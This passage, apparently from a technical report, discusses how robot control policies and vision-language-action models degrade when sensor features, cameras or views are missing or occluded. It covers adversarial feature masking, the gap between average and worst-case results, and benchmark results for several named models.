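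In another experiment, targets or obstacles moved during the task, and no observations were missing. The version that plans once succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 43.6% for the controller that updates its plan. Withholding observations while the target moves would be a much harder test of robustness than the one that produced the flat curve.

### Averages and worst cases

Even a policy that uses its observations well can have a weakness that an average over random gaps doesn't reveal. *Admissable* formalizes this problem with its adversary, which hides up to k features for a whole episode. If U contains every set of features it can choose, the aim of training is to find

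$$\max_\pi \min_{u\in U} v_u^\pi(s_0)$$

where v is the policy's expected return from the starting state s₀ with the features in u missing. A random test replaces the minimum with an average, and the two can be very far apart. Suppose a robot has d features and a policy loses its entire return if one of them is missing, but nothing if any other is. Hiding one feature at random then lowers the average return by only 1/d.

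The experiments covered k = 1 on three simulated robots. Hopper has 11 features, so a single fatal feature would lower the average by 9%. Walker has 17, so the drop would be 6%. Ant has 105, so the average would fall by less than 1% and the policy would appear almost perfectly robust.

Independent masking can hide the same weakness in another way. If each feature is visible with probability 0.9 at each step, the chance that a particular feature stays hidden throughout a given run of ten steps is one in ten billion. A curve from such a test therefore gives almost no information about what happens when a sensor breaks permanently.

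The study compared two ways of training with one missing feature per episode. The baseline chose the feature uniformly at random. The adversarial method regularly measured the average return a_i with each feature i missing, and then hid that feature with probability

$$p_i\propto\frac{1}{a_i-l+\epsilon}$$

where l is a lower bound on the return and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With l = 0, a feature whose loss cuts the return to 100 comes up ten times as often as one whose loss leaves 1,000. The policy therefore practises most without the features it depends on most. Missing features became zeros, and a flag told the policy which one was missing.

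The researchers then compared the return each policy achieved without its most important feature, averaged over five training runs. The adversarial method did better on all three robots, and its advantage grew with the number of features. On Ant, losing that feature was still catastrophic for the uniformly trained policy, even though it had been trained with missing features throughout. With 105 features to choose from, any particular one would have been missing in only about 1% of training episodes.

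These results appear only as curves, so the size of the gains is hard to state precisely. Both kinds of policy trained with missing features, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained under full observation would do. It also doesn't cover redundant features, such as the readings of two identical thermometers, where performance suffers only if both are missing. Testing every pair of features on Ant would take 5,460 tests.

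Averages over episodes can hide failures too. Suppose two policies score 100 in every episode under full observation. At q = 0.7, policy A scores 80 in every episode, while policy B scores 100 in 80% of episodes and 0 in the other 20%. Both have a mean retention of 80%. If a score below 50 counts as a failure, A never fails, while B has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten episodes.

A test can miss rarer failures. A policy that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of completing 20 episodes without failing. Even 100 episodes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence. Reporting the average of the worst 5% of episodes would separate A from B, since A's average would be 80 and B's would be 0. On tasks that a robot either completes or doesn't, the mean score gives the failure rate, but a dropped cup lowers it as much as a collision with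 a person does.

### Robots that lose a camera

Tolerating flicker is weak evidence that a policy will tolerate a permanent failure. At q = 0.5, only 3% of flicker gaps last longer than five steps, so a policy that copes with gaps of up to five steps would look robust even though it could fail if a camera stopped working permanently.

Recent evidence about such failures comes from tests of vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 18 simulated kitchen tasks with 50 scenes each.

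With all cameras working, π0.5 succeeded in 362 of the 900 scenes and GR00T N1.5 in 405. The researchers then reran each model's successful scenes with the same random seeds, but switched off some of the cameras after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the model had originally taken and left them off. The table shows the share of successes each model kept for each switch-off time, averaged over the 18 tasks.

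| Cameras lost | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera | 17%, 22%, 31% | 17%, 27%, 38% |
| Both third-person cameras | 34%, 36%, 48% | 25%, 28%, 41% |
| All cameras | 4%, 9%, 18% | 5%, 9%, 12% |

Losing the single wrist camera lowered performance more than losing both third-person cameras, and none of these falls is gentle. The missing images may not explain all the failures, because the benchmark also makes the model replan at the moment of the interruption. If a model often fails even with every camera working, replanning could turn a lucky success into a failure. A control run that replans at the same moment with all cameras on would show how often this happens.

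Part of the loss was avoidable. Jiang and colleagues trained GR00T N1.5 further with some views missing and gave it predicted images in place of the lost ones. On pick-and-place tasks, it then kept 62% of its successes after losing the third-person cameras at the earliest moment, up from 17%. When it lost all its cameras at that moment, it kept only 5%, up from zero. But on tasks with small appliances, it kept 53% after losing all its cameras at the latest moment, perhaps because by then it only needed to finish a movement it had already lined up.

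The benchmark's scoring rule gives a model full credit if losing a camera has no effect, even if the model never relied on that camera. This is reasonable for someone who only wants the robot to keep working, but the score doesn't distinguish a model that compensates for a lost view from one that had ignored it.

### Objects that block the view

Occlusion differs from flicker because what is hidden depends on the scene, and the hidden part may be what the robot needs. In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed an extra object between the main camera and something important to the task. They created 2,000 such scenes and tested five vision-language-action models using only the main camera. The table gives success rates in percent.

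| Model | Ordinary scenes | All occluded scenes | Object to move hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96 | 48 | 35 | 78 | 17 |
| OpenVLA | 93 | 41 | 29 | 67 | 13 |
| π0.5 | 90 | 41 | 30 | 68 | 10 |
| π0 | 89 | 49 | 41 | 71 | 25 |
| UniVLA | 88 | 57 | 48 | 82 | 28 |

UniVLA had the lowest success rate in ordinary scenes and the highest in occluded ones. All five models did much better when the destination was hidden than when the object to be moved was hidden. Li and colleagues suggest that grasping an object requires more precision than putting it down.

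Before accepting a scene, the researchers replayed the original demonstration in it to make sure the task was still possible. A controller that replayed the right recording without camera input would therefore have succeeded in every scene, and its curve would have been flat. The models did worse because they were using their cameras. Part of their loss may also have come from the added object being unfamiliar, which a test with the same object placed where it blocks nothing would measure.

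The experiment also shows that hiding one source of information at a time can be misleading. In ordinary scenes, removing the wrist camera lowered the models' success rates by only 2 to 8 percentage points, which made the camera seem almost redundant. When something blocked the main camera's view, having the wrist camera raised success rates by 22 to 46 points.

Neither study varied q continuously, so their results give separate points rather than full degradation curves. For language-model agents that work through text, a search found no study that tested a range of conditions from full to partial observation.
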